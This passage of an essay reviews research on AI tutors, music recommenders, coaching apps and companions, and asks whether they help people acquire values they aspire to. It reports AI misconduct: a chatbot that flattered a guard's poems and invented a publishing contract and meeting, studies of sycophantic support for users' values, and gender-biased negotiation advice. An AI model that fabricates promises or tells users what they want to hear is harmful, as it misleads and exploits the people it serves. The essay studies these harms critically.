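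OpenAI built study mode by writing instructions for the model, with advice from teachers and scientists. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short blog post about the launch, quotes the company's list of desired behaviours, which includes "fostering curiosity". So OpenAI had something like interest in mind as well as exam results. Behaviour that depends on written instructions can be inconsistent, and OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

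Students can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation. This lets them act on what they want in the moment, which seems right for an adult who has chosen to learn something. But a student is most likely to turn it off late at night with an essay due, when she most wants the answer and perhaps most needs the practice. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, parents can restrict this a little by scheduling study hours during which a teenager's new conversations start in study mode. The schedule doesn't apply to old conversations, so a teenager could presumably avoid it by continuing one of those.

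OpenAI tested two versions of study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, and a control group used ordinary web searches with AI summaries turned off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher than the control group. In neuroscience, OpenAI couldn't distinguish the two groups' scores, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. Because the control group didn't use AI, the experiment can't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT, which is the alternative for a student deciding whether to turn study mode on.

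Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a longer trial, in which 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone took part for eight weeks. Teachers in the Guided Learning group were asked to use the feature in half of their weekly lessons, about 12 hours in all. Their pupils' results improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other pupils, and 69 per cent of pupils engaged with the feature. But these pupils had a teacher in the room and scheduled lessons in which to use it.

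People studying alone have neither. Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers, according to FutureEd, an education think tank. Some instructors in the 19-university trial found that use was very uneven, and one said that a few students used the tool a lot while the rest used it once. A study mode can help students who choose to keep it on, but the classroom trials can't show how many people would.

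### Music that a listener doesn't like yet

Someone in Jane's position is more likely to turn to a streaming service than to a tutor. The service chooses songs with a recommender system, a program that selects items for people without waiting for a specific request. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, explain that most recommenders look for patterns across users, on the principle that people who liked this also liked that. This can find Jane something to enjoy tonight. But if she skips three quartets in a row, the recommender will probably treat the skips as dislike, even though she may just have been tired.

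In a 2022 study, Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen tested a tool for listeners who want to explore an unfamiliar genre. Participants used it in four sessions over six weeks. The first playlist either stayed close to the listener's existing taste or ventured further from it. This starting point affected how far people explored early on, but its influence faded in later sessions. By the end, the top tracks in participants' Spotify profiles had moved somewhat closer to the genre they had chosen.

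This is better evidence than clicks inside the tool, because people's top tracks reflect what they play outside the sessions. It suggests that their listening changed, at least slightly. It is harder to say whether their taste changed. Someone may play a new playlist while cooking because it is convenient, without hearing more in the music than before. Six weeks is also a short time to acquire a taste.

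In the study, though, the listener named the genre, which doesn't happen with most recommenders. That makes the tool more like the assistant in the 30-evening example, which played quartets because its user hoped to love them. An ordinary recommender has to guess from behaviour, and Stray and colleagues list feedback that doesn't rely on behaviour as one of the field's open problems. A simple version of such feedback would let Jane say "I didn't enjoy this, but keep playing it to me."

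Stray and colleagues also separate control over a recommender from agency, meaning control over the rest of one's life. Jane has control if she can ask for less pop, and agency if the service helps her become someone who goes to concerts. Neither is the same as feeling in charge. They cite research in which controls that did nothing still made users more satisfied, so the fact that people like a company's "explore" button doesn't show that it broadens their taste.

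The commercial incentives are mixed. A subscription service needs listeners to stay for years, and learning to love a new kind of music gives them a good reason to. But Stray and colleagues say that current designs struggle with long-term outcomes, which makes it easier to improve what people play this week. A service that solved this problem would still have to ask Jane what music she was hoping to love.

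### Whether a tutor has to care

Some philosophers think AI tutors could never do what a good teacher does, however much they improve. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, start from the idea that anyone who makes a claim takes on a duty to defend it. A lecturer who says a theorem is true can be asked why, and is answerable if she is wrong. An AI system can produce the same sentence, but on their view it can't be answerable for anything. They call its output bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth, and they stress that bullshit can be accurate.

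Universities often respond by telling students to check what the AI has told them. Flenady and Sparrow consider this perverse, because beginners can't yet judge such claims. They also argue that students come to care about a discipline's standards through teachers who represent those standards and have invested in them. Callard's teacher, with her "Another sentence," fits this description well. If students wrote mainly for machines, and machines marked the work, Flenady and Sparrow expect that students would gradually stop feeling responsible to the discipline. They would then have less reason to do the checking that universities ask of them.

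Adam Zweber, a philosopher at UNC-Wilmington, argues in *AI Can't Replace Teachers (Entirely)*, on the Blog of the APA, that students would need human teachers as role models even if AI beat classroom teaching on every ordinary written test. He thinks a teenager who saw the young Rolling Stones play might want to start a band, but doubts that an equally good performance by a machine would have the same effect. Similarly, he writes, people take up running after watching the Olympics, not documentaries about cheetahs. Students who see that a teacher loves a subject can imagine loving it themselves. Zweber thinks current AI has no such love to show, and that students who know this will find its enthusiasm less inspiring.

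Zweber has already conceded the point about exams, so exam results can't refute him. The results do bear on what Flenady and Sparrow say about responsibility. In Turkey, teachers wrote the solutions that GPT Tutor relied on. At the 19 universities, instructors designed and revised the tools, and students could ask them about the tools. These arrangements suggest that a school can use AI tutors and still keep a person answerable for what the tutors teach, though that doesn't help someone learning alone with an ordinary chatbot.

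The same facts limit what the trials can show in favour of AI. The Harvard students took their one AI lesson as part of Kestin's course, and the Sierra Leonean pupils still had their usual teachers. If some of them became more interested in maths or physics, a teacher who cared about the subject may have been the reason. Northcutt and colleagues compared AI tutors with human tutors, but only for one hour and on material that few people aspire to care about. We therefore don't know whether AI tutoring without a teacher makes students care less about a subject, as the philosophers predict. Li and colleagues found no change in engagement, which is slight evidence against a large decline, but their estimate was imprecise and their measures were crude.

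Zweber's argument makes a stronger case for human examples than for human teachers. Paul Pena found his example of throat singing without a teacher, and a book or a recording can convey someone's love of a subject. An AI tutor could play Jane an interview in which a cellist explains what she listens for in a late Beethoven quartet. The enthusiasm would be the cellist's, and Jane would know it was real. Recommenders already do part of this, since most of what they recommend is the work of people who cared enough to make it. Neither a recording nor an AI can easily replace the investment that Flenady and Sparrow describe, in which someone who loves the subject takes an interest in a particular student.

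Zweber also predicts that enthusiasm inspires people less when they know it is mimicked. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of students the same enthusiastic introduction to a subject, telling one group that a teacher wrote it and the other that an AI did, and comparing how many in each group kept studying the subject after the course ended. If the groups behaved alike, his view would look weaker.

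Much depends on what schools do with the time AI tutors save. Kestin hopes that students will learn the basics at home, so that class time can go to harder problems and group work. In *A principled way to think about AI in education*, Finkelstein (2025) lists motivation, identity and purpose among the things teachers cultivate, and urges teachers to decide which parts of their work humans must keep doing. But one instructor in the 19-university trial told Li and colleagues that fewer students now came to office hours. Some of those who stopped coming may have needed only an answer about logistics, but a student like Jane might have come with a homework question and stayed to ask what the teacher hears in the music.

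## AI coaches and companions

It is harder to test whether Nora has become more patient, or a shy person more sociable, than whether a pupil has learned maths. Before 2015, psychologists had hardly studied whether people can make such changes on purpose. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports that an average of 60 per cent of young adults across many countries want to change their personality.

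### Changing one's character on purpose

*Volitional personality trait change* (2015) reports two early experiments by Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley. Students said which of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience) they wanted to change, then rated their own personalities repeatedly over 16 weeks. Those who wanted more of a trait tended to end up with more of it, by their own ratings.

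Hudson and Fraley also tried to help half the students in each experiment. In the first, which had 135 students, the helped group each week listed three ways to bring about the change. They wrote vague things like "be more sociable" and changed less than the students who got no help, as Jarrett (2015) explains in *You can change your personality at will*. In the second, which had 151 students, the helped group made specific plans, such as phoning a particular friend to suggest lunch, and decided in what situation they would carry out each one. They changed more than the others, but the changes were still very modest, and only the students themselves judged them.

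In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) examined whether wanting to change is enough. They offered 377 students weekly "challenges" for 15 weeks. Someone who wanted to become more extraverted might begin by writing down questions to ask people, then say hello to a stranger, and later introduce herself and ask two of the questions. On average, accepting challenges didn't predict change, but completing them did for most traits. A student who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to gain nearly a fifth of a standard deviation in extraversion over the semester.

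Among students who had completed the same number of challenges, those who had accepted more tended to move away from the trait they wanted, except when that trait was openness. Perhaps repeated failure convinced them that they were shyer than they had thought, or signing up felt like progress in itself. Since the students chose how much to do, those who were already becoming more outgoing may have found the challenges easier. Still, the result should worry designers of coaching apps, because it is much easier to get users to accept goals than to get them to follow through.

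The largest trial of the period tested PEACH, a smartphone coach that predates today's language models. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-month programme with 1,523 participants. A chatbot contacted them twice a day with small tasks, feedback and encouragement (*Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*). About a quarter of the participants wanted to become more extraverted.

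People who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and those who wanted less rated themselves 0.58 lower. Stieger and colleagues also asked friends, relatives and partners, who saw an increase of 0.35 in people who wanted more of a trait but no clear change in people who wanted less. Both kinds of change were still there three months after the programme ended.

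The observers' ratings make it less likely that people had only changed how they described themselves, although a friend who knew about the coaching might have been looking for improvement. The control group started the programme after a month, so only the first month allows a comparison with people who had no coach, and it is unclear how much of the later change would have happened anyway.

In *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research*, Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024) pooled results from seven studies of such programmes. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.43. They estimate that people who want to change but get no help change by about 0.14 in three months, and people in general by about 0.04. The effect on extraversion was larger, at 0.38, but that figure rests on only three results. For agreeableness,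 probably the nearest of the five traits to Nora's patience, the effect was 0.15 and could easily have been zero.

So people can probably change their character a little on purpose, and some help makes a difference. But a personality test records how someone usually behaves and feels, not what they value, so the scores of a self-cultivator and an aspirant could rise by the same amount.

### Coaches built on language models

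A modern chatbot can discuss a person's goals at length, which PEACH could not. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) tested whether this helps. The researchers asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. Some discussed their goals for about 22 minutes with Leon, a coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Others answered written questions on similar topics, and a control group only typed in their goals.

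Two weeks later, people rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had talked to Leon averaged 3.45, those with the written questions 3.34 and the control group 3.02. Leon was clearly better than no help but not measurably better than the questions. (The analysis covers only 323 of the 517, because the others dropped out or failed attention checks.)

Leon made people feel more accountable for what they did next. Callard's teacher did something similar by expecting another sentence, and this might get Jane through a dull month of symphonies. But Leon had no effect on self-concordance, the psychological term for how far people pursue a goal for their own reasons rather than because of outside pressure. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that people in all three groups had chosen their own goals, which left little room for improvement, and that two weeks may be too short for this kind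 of motivation to matter. For an aspirant, feeling accountable to a coach is at best a temporary incentive, like a grade.

Leon also got people to write much more specific goals, which scored 2.04 out of 4 for specificity, compared with 0.85 with the written questions. That specificity is useful to someone who wants a promotion, but it could mislead Nora, who hopes to find out what her colleague enjoys about listening. If a coach pressed her for a deadline and a measurable result, she might settle on "interrupt nobody in Monday's meeting". She could do that every Monday for a year without learning what her colleague enjoys.

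*GROW* (2026) describes a more flexible coach for students. The coach first asks what matters to them in education or work, relationships, health and leisure, and how closely they have been living by it. Students can start with vague goals and revise them as the goals become clearer. This suits aspirants better, although the opening questions work best for people who can already say what they value.

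In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, with or without a language-model coach called Beebo. Both groups became more active, and the number of people meeting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. Beebo produced no visible advantage in activity, but the people who had it reported enjoying exercise more, believed more strongly in its benefits, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal.

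The stronger belief fits self-cultivation, since these people presumably already cared about their health. The enjoyment is closer to what Katsafanas set out to acquire by running. Jörke and colleagues think such changes of outlook may help people keep exercising long term. That is plausible, but four weeks is too short to tell, and they designed the study to explore how people used the app, not to establish differences between the groups.

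Nora could practise listening with a simulated person. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people each had three short text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a man who had lost his job. Some got personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations. An AI judge scored how well participants encouraged the other person to talk, acknowledged feelings and avoided unwanted advice.

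About 22 per cent of the people with the AI coach improved by more than chance variation would explain, compared with 9 per cent of those who watched two short videos by a human coach and 3 per cent of those who practised without feedback. In a follow-up test, independent human raters tended to find the higher-scoring conversations more empathic. Kumar and colleagues also found that people often felt empathy but failed to express it, and that those who described themselves as empathic were no better at expressing it.

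This is good evidence that AI feedback can improve a skill within a single session. Nora needs this skill, because a person who keeps interrupting with advice can't find out what listening is like. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone listened better to a real colleague a month later, or came to enjoy it. Nora might simply ask a general chatbot for help, as many people now do. The review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* found hardly any research on the effects of doing that.

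### Conversations with an improved self

Some designers try to motivate people by showing them who they could become. In *Future You* (2024), Pataranutaporn and colleagues let people aged 18 to 30 chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. The system used what each person said about their life and goals, aged their photograph, and invented memories of the years in between. After a brief conversation, people reported less anxiety and a stronger sense of connection with their future selves.

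The users specified the goals, but the language model made up nearly everything else, including how the years in between had turned out. That matters because, as L. A. Paul argues, people can't know what a transformed life would be like until they live it. If a simulated 60-year-old says that the long training was worth it, that testimony is invented, even though it seems to supply the missing information. If Jane talked to a future Jane who loved music, she might hear her own daydream about the concert hall again, with more convincing detail. Feeling calmer and closer to that person would benefit the present Jane, but it wouldn't show that she had made any progress.

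*AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an improved self much closer to the present one. Twenty Korean adults practised spoken English by acting out situations like ordering coffee. One version of the system corrected each sentence a learner spoke and repeated it in a clone of the learner's voice. Another gave the same kind of correction in a neutral synthetic voice, and a third showed written corrections.

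On a six-point scale of emotional engagement, learners rated the cloned voice 4.83, the neutral voice 4.77 and the written corrections 4.03. Hearing the sentence rephrased seemed to help, but hearing it in one's own voice made no measurable difference. In interviews, though, 13 of the 20 learners chose the clone as the most motivating version. One said it made them think, "I could speak like this too." Another envied the confident stranger in the neutral version.

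Park and colleagues ran a single session of about an hour and didn't test learning, so we can't tell from the ratings or interviews whether anyone's English improved. Nine learners said the clone supported learning best, and nine chose the written corrections. The learners also reported participating more carefully with the written corrections than with the clone, though one felt hurt by having every mistake listed. Some of the less pleasant feedback may have taught more.

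The learners wanted to speak better English, but the designers decided what better English should sound like. An early version of the voice clone was so fluent that people didn't recognise themselves. The designers then had learners record themselves in their first language, so that the clone would keep their voice but speak English with a nearly standard accent. A learner who wanted to speak fluently with a Korean accent would instead have heard their own voice in the accent the designers chose. Park and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest letting users choose which qualities to improve.

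The AI that played the barista responded only to the corrected version of what a learner said. Learners could therefore have a smooth conversation without making themselves understood, much as Nora could keep Tom happy by sending kind messages that an assistant had written. This takes the pressure off beginners, but if they want the achievement to be their own, at some point they need a barista who responds to what they actually said.

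### Companions and loneliness

Companion AI is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. It usually comes with no promise to improve its users. Some users hope it will help them become more at ease with people, while others just want company for the evening.

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must have had one too.

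The survey can't show what causes what. Lonely people may look for an AI companion, or using one may make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Moving to a new town could also make someone both lonely and curious about chatbots.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people who used a chatbot daily for four weeks. They became slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with real people and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

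In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, participants chatted with a companion for at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks, while a comparison group played word games. The companion had no detectable effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, its users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people than the comparison group did after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49).

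This is the closest these trials come to testing whether a companion helps someone become sociable, and the result is mixed. A stronger desire for company could be the start of a change, but three weeks with a companion didn't visibly change anybody's social life, and Hudson and colleagues found with their challenges that people who want to change but don't act on it tend to stay as they were. According to the summary of the trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), those who wanted to connect also tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with others. This pattern comes from self-reports, so it doesn't show that seeing the chatbot as human caused the larger effects.

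This trial gave little support to fears of addiction. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But the researchers assigned people to use the companion, and someone who seeks one out at a bad time in their life might find it much harder to give up.

Other findings from 2026 conflict. De Freitas and colleagues conclude in *AI companions reduce loneliness* that companions help. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being and attributes this to reduced contact with people, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a benefit from giving AI up. These results could all be right. A companion might make a lonely evening easier but, over several months, replace evenings that would have led to a friendship. If so, serving who someone is now and serving who they want to become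 would have opposite effects on their loneliness.

### A business that loses successful users

Suppose a shy man called Karim pays £10 a month for an AI companion because he hopes to become comfortable with people. If it works, and he cancels after three months because he is out with friends most evenings, the company earns £30. If he finds the companion easier to talk to than people and stays for two years, it earns £240. A company funded by advertising has the same problem, because its revenue depends on how many minutes he spends with the companion. Either company earns more if Karim stays attached to the companion than if he becomes the person he hoped to be.

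The companion's designers could keep Karim lonely without anyone at the company wanting that, simply by comparing two versions and keeping the one that people use more. In the exercise study, people with Beebo spent more than five times as long in the app as the others, but they were no more active. A designer who judged the app by time spent would have considered Beebo a huge success. Jörke and colleagues warn that the companion-like features that increased engagement could also encourage attachment and overreliance.

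Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem either. Immediately after setting their goals, people were much more willing to recommend Leon than the written questions, but they later made about the same progress with either. The sense of accountability that makes a coach effective could also make the coach harder to leave, if cancelling felt like letting somebody down.

Plenty of human helpers also lose clients by succeeding, as a driving instructor does whenever a pupil passes the test. But her lessons can't replace being able to drive, and pupils who pass recommend her to their friends. An AI companion can become a substitute for what Karim wanted to learn from it, and it competes for his evenings mainly with the friends he hopes to make.

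A company could reply that shy people need somewhere to practise where nobody will laugh at them. There is some evidence for this. Several of the language learners said they relaxed when talking to the AI and worried less about mistakes. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults with current or former AI partners, found that participants gained confidence about future relationships, learned to communicate and manage their emotions, and understood better what they wanted from a human partner. That last benefit sounds like aspiration, since they were discovering what they could want from a relationship.

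But these were people's own impressions, and some participants also described the relationship as an addiction they couldn't control. A quarter of them thought their AI companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. It's unclear how many were practising for a human relationship and how many had stopped looking for one.

The empathy experiment also suggests that practice isn't enough. Talking to simulated people without feedback improved hardly anyone, while feedback helped about one person in five. A companion that accepts whatever Karim says gives him practice without feedback. He might learn more from one that told him he had talked about himself for ten minutes and asked it nothing, but he would probably like it less and might cancel for the wrong reason. A companion that always agrees with him may even set him back. A 2026 paper, *Sycophantic AI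 makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, describes one way this could happen.

Acceptance may still help at the beginning. Someone who is ashamed of being shy may need to feel less ashamed before he can risk a conversation, and research on the Michelangelo phenomenon suggests that a partner who sees people as they are now can help them become who they want to be. But he then has to talk to somebody, and both of the better-tested approaches to changing character, the specific plans and the weekly challenges, had people phone a friend or greet a stranger.

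None of this applies to users who don't want to change. A housebound woman who enjoys talking to a companion in the evenings, and has no wish to meet more people, isn't failing at anything. The company has a conflict of interest only when a user has said they hope to become more sociable, or when it advertises the companion as a way to do that.

In those cases the company could change how it charges. Karim could pay a fixed price for a three-month course, so the company would earn nothing extra by keeping him. At the start he could say what would count as success, such as having lunch with colleagues without dreading it. The companion could ask about that every few weeks and suggest when he might need it less. Companies that make money from long subscriptions have little reason to do this unless customers or regulators demand it.

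Customers would also need evidence other than the company's usage figures. *Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann et al., 2026) calls for trials of personality-change programmes that compare them with other active treatments, follow people for a long time, and combine self-reports with behaviour and the judgement of people who know them. It also warns that such programmes could pressure people to conform, which in Karim's case might mean treating a contented quiet person as someone who needs fixing. A similar trial of companions could recruit people who say they want to be more sociable, give half a companion and the other half a list of challenges, and a year later ask the participants' friends how often they see them.

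## How an AI can come to define the aspiration

Karim pays for an AI companion because he hopes to become comfortable with people. After a year, he might still have few friends, but he might say he has learned that he is a private person who never needed them. He may have worked this out by thinking about his life, or the companion may have suggested it, and he liked the idea and they have both repeated it ever since. In the second case, the companion has changed his goal, perhaps without his knowing.

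Aspirants are unusually exposed to this kind of influence. Someone who wants a mortgage knows what she is after, and she will notice if an adviser tries to sell her a pension. An aspirant's goal is unfinished, so anyone who helps her has to add to it, and on Callard's account that is partly why she goes to other people. She also can't check what they add, because she would have to judge it by a value she doesn't hold yet. If a teacher told Jane that loving music mostly means recognising composers within four bars, Jane might practise that for a year before she suspected there was anything else.

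### Completing a vague goal

Suppose Amina, who is 17, tells an AI assistant that she would like a job that helps people. Many jobs do, including nursing, plumbing and tax advice. The assistant immediately replies with a plan for becoming a children's nurse, including which subjects to take, where to apply and why the work would mean so much to her. Nothing in the plan is false, but Amina had never thought about hospitals before, and now the only future she can picture is the one the assistant described in detail.

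Aspirations usually form slowly, out of people we admire, things we try and disappointments. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) worries that an AI can turn these loose beginnings into a finished plan that feels like the person's own before she understands its drawbacks or alternatives. Ji calls this algorithmic compression.

In an experiment reported in *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), participants all answered the same questions about themselves. Some then wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each, while the others typed out, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their answers. The AI-written goals undermined people's motivation. This is slightly reassuring, because it suggests that people don't easily adopt a goal that something else has worded for them. But few people copy out an AI's text word for word in real life.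 Amina would probably change a few phrases, and she might then feel that the plan was hers without having thought about it any further.

An AI that asks questions seems less likely to define someone's aspiration than one that proposes plans. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), young adults explored careers with an AI that played an older version of themselves, and its questions often led them to reconsider how they saw themselves. Some still treated it as a fortune-teller. One participant wished it would "just tell me the answer", and an assistant built to please its users might well do so.

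### Descriptions that come true

Lang uses the name Interference Problem for the danger that an adviser, while trying to describe what a user values, ends up changing it. With Karim, it might happen like this:

1. After a few conversations on evenings when he is tired, the companion infers that he prefers his own company.
2. It tells him so, and he believes it because it remembers their conversations better than he does.
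3. He turns down two invitations that he now expects not to enjoy.
4. The companion's records show more evenings alone, and its description of him has become accurate.

A developer who tested only the accuracy of the companion's predictions would conclude that the companion was getting to know Karim better. The assistant that turned a pop listener into a devoted fan of ambient music could have passed the same test.

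Lang expects the risk to depend on how often people consult an adviser, how seriously they take it, how it talks to them, and how impressionable or isolated they are. Lang suggests that an adviser could keep to factual claims in neutral words by default, and that users could choose a more forceful one. Telling Karim "You've declined four of the last five invitations" rather than "You're a private person" leaves him to decide what the pattern means. The neutral version is better, but the choice of facts still influences him, since the companion could have mentioned the fifth invitation, which he accepted and enjoyed. Lang accepts that some influence is unavoidable, because an adviser that never affected anyone would be useless.

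### Ranking futures

Ji borrows the word "opting" from Ullmann-Margalit, who uses it for irreversible choices that change who one is. The illusion of opting arises when people seem to face such a choice but are losing the ability to make it. According to Ji, AI systems can keep up the appearance of choice while people are drifting.

Suppose a careers website shows Amina ten jobs, each with a percentage for how well it fits her, and nursing comes first with 91 per cent. She can click on any of them, but the percentages make some jobs look more sensible to consider than others, and she can't see how the website calculated them. The figure for nursing might be a sound estimate of how likely she is to finish the training. But it can't measure whether she would find a nurse's life worthwhile once she was living it, which Paul argues nobody can know beforehand. Ji worries that a single number,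 presented confidently, makes both questions look settled.

AI advice can also repeat old patterns. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested how leading language models advised otherwise equivalent men and women on negotiating for a job. The models recommended lower salary targets for the women. They also gave more priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and to pay, mobility and advancement for men. The candidates were invented, so the experiments don't show what people do with the advice.

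Designers can't necessarily fix this by building a system that actively promotes certain careers to under-represented groups, a case that *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) considers. Such a system could still narrow the range of professional futures women imagine for themselves, and could also shape what other people expect a successful woman to be like.

### Praise

Ji begins with a man who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard in Guangdong, China, and spent his spare time reading and writing poems. A chatbot was one of the few conversation partners willing to discuss them at length. Over several months it went from praise to promises, claiming to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30 per cent royalty, and telling him where in his town to meet an agent and sign. He prepared carefully, but the meeting never happened. When he realised the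 chatbot had invented everything, he printed more than 500 pages of their conversations and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

The praise may have done harm before the invented contract did, though the contract is more shocking. Someone learning to write poems needs to hear which lines don't work, just as Callard needed a tutor to mark her Greek. Constant praise can persuade an aspirant that she has nothing left to learn. If the guard had hoped to write better poems, the chatbot may also have replaced that goal with the ambition of being a published poet.

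Ji sees the same predicament in a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while AI is also taking over the simpler programming that beginners used to do. This comparison is less convincing because the student has chosen a trade whose prospects are changing, as many people did before her, and nobody has told her anything false about her talent or values. She needs better forecasts and a chance to retrain rather than the honest critic the guard needed.

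Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, measured how often Anthropic's Claude goes along with the values that people express. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on fact. In 64.3 per cent of these, the user expressed values that Claude could respond to. Claude supported the user's values in about two-thirds of those cases. It acknowledged them neutrally in 15 per cent, reframed them in 10 per cent and resisted them in 8 per cent. (Reframing means accepting the person's concern but suggesting another way to look at it.)

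Support can be appropriate, since many people express values that deserve it. In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges, Claude expressed the same value as the user. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was a suitable response or sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Claude mostly reserved strong resistance for people who seemed to want harmful or unethical content, so someone with an ordinary but romantic picture of who they want to become would seldom have met much resistance.

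Reframing was unusually common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where users often said they valued self-improvement and Claude responded with values such as "emotional validation". Claude might have been talking people out of a harsh ideal, or comforting people who wanted to change. The percentages don't distinguish between these. Most of the conversations were also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

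### One adviser for many people

A teacher with a narrow idea of a good life may influence a few hundred students, but one AI model can advise millions of people. Suppose 1,000 people tell the same assistant that they would like to do something creative. Without advice, 300 would take up writing, the most popular choice, and the other 700 would choose photography, pottery, dance and so on. If the assistant knows nothing else about them, writing is its best guess for each person, so it suggests writing to all 1,000. If half of the 700 accept, 650 people end up writing, and the group is much less varied even though each suggestion was reasonable.

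Real assistants know more than this about their users, and a good one would offer several suggestions, but there are still grounds for concern. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, argue that generative AI output tends towards an average that rarely reflects the particular person who asked for it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, cite two 2024 studies of creative ideas and writing that found that using AI assistants can make people's work more alike.

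Findings about similar essays may not extend to people's lives, and researchers don't seem to have tested whether people who plan their futures with the same AI end up with more similar goals. The closest experiment, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), had language models choose goals in a learning task that people had also done. The models differed more from the most similar human than individual people differed from one another. This is a reason not to let an AI choose someone's goals, but it doesn't show that people copy its choices.

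### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude could weaken people's control over their own lives. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Anthropic, where Sharma worked on the study, gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might mislead them about which other jobs would suit them, or lead them to put titles and pay above the creative fulfilment they really value. It might also write a cover letter that leaves out what drives them, and they might send it unchanged.

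A single conversation seldom shows what somebody's values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. In a moderate case involving value judgements, a user might regularly ask Claude to rule on right and wrong, for example with "tell me if I'm a good person". In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgement to Claude. A newer Claude model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, with these approximate results.

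| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort somebody's beliefs. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5 per cent on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 per cent on software. Education and careers were also below 1 per cent in Anthropic's chart. That is little reassurance for Amina, because the classifier was designed to detect people handing over their judgement or accepting falsehoods, and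 she could adopt the nursing plan without doing either.

In most of the worrying conversations, users willingly sought Claude's judgement. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", received a definite answer and seldom argued. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had gone on to make value judgements or take actions that weren't true to their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Training models to earn users' approval could therefore make this problem worse.

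Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had really happened. They found them for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and for distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which someone's value judgements had become distorted, but they warn that this doesn't prove it never happens, because they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation.

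This gap is harder to close with aspirants. Their values change over months, across many conversations, and someone who had taken on the AI's values might feel grateful rather than regretful. The definition also compares people's judgements with values they already hold. When Nora first decides that a slow conversation was worth having, her judgement doesn't fit her old values, but the mismatch could be progress. The study therefore can't show how often an AI takes over an aspiration, but it does show that some people ask Claude to make their judgements for them, that Claude often does, and that they approve at the time.

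### Covert hints and open conversations

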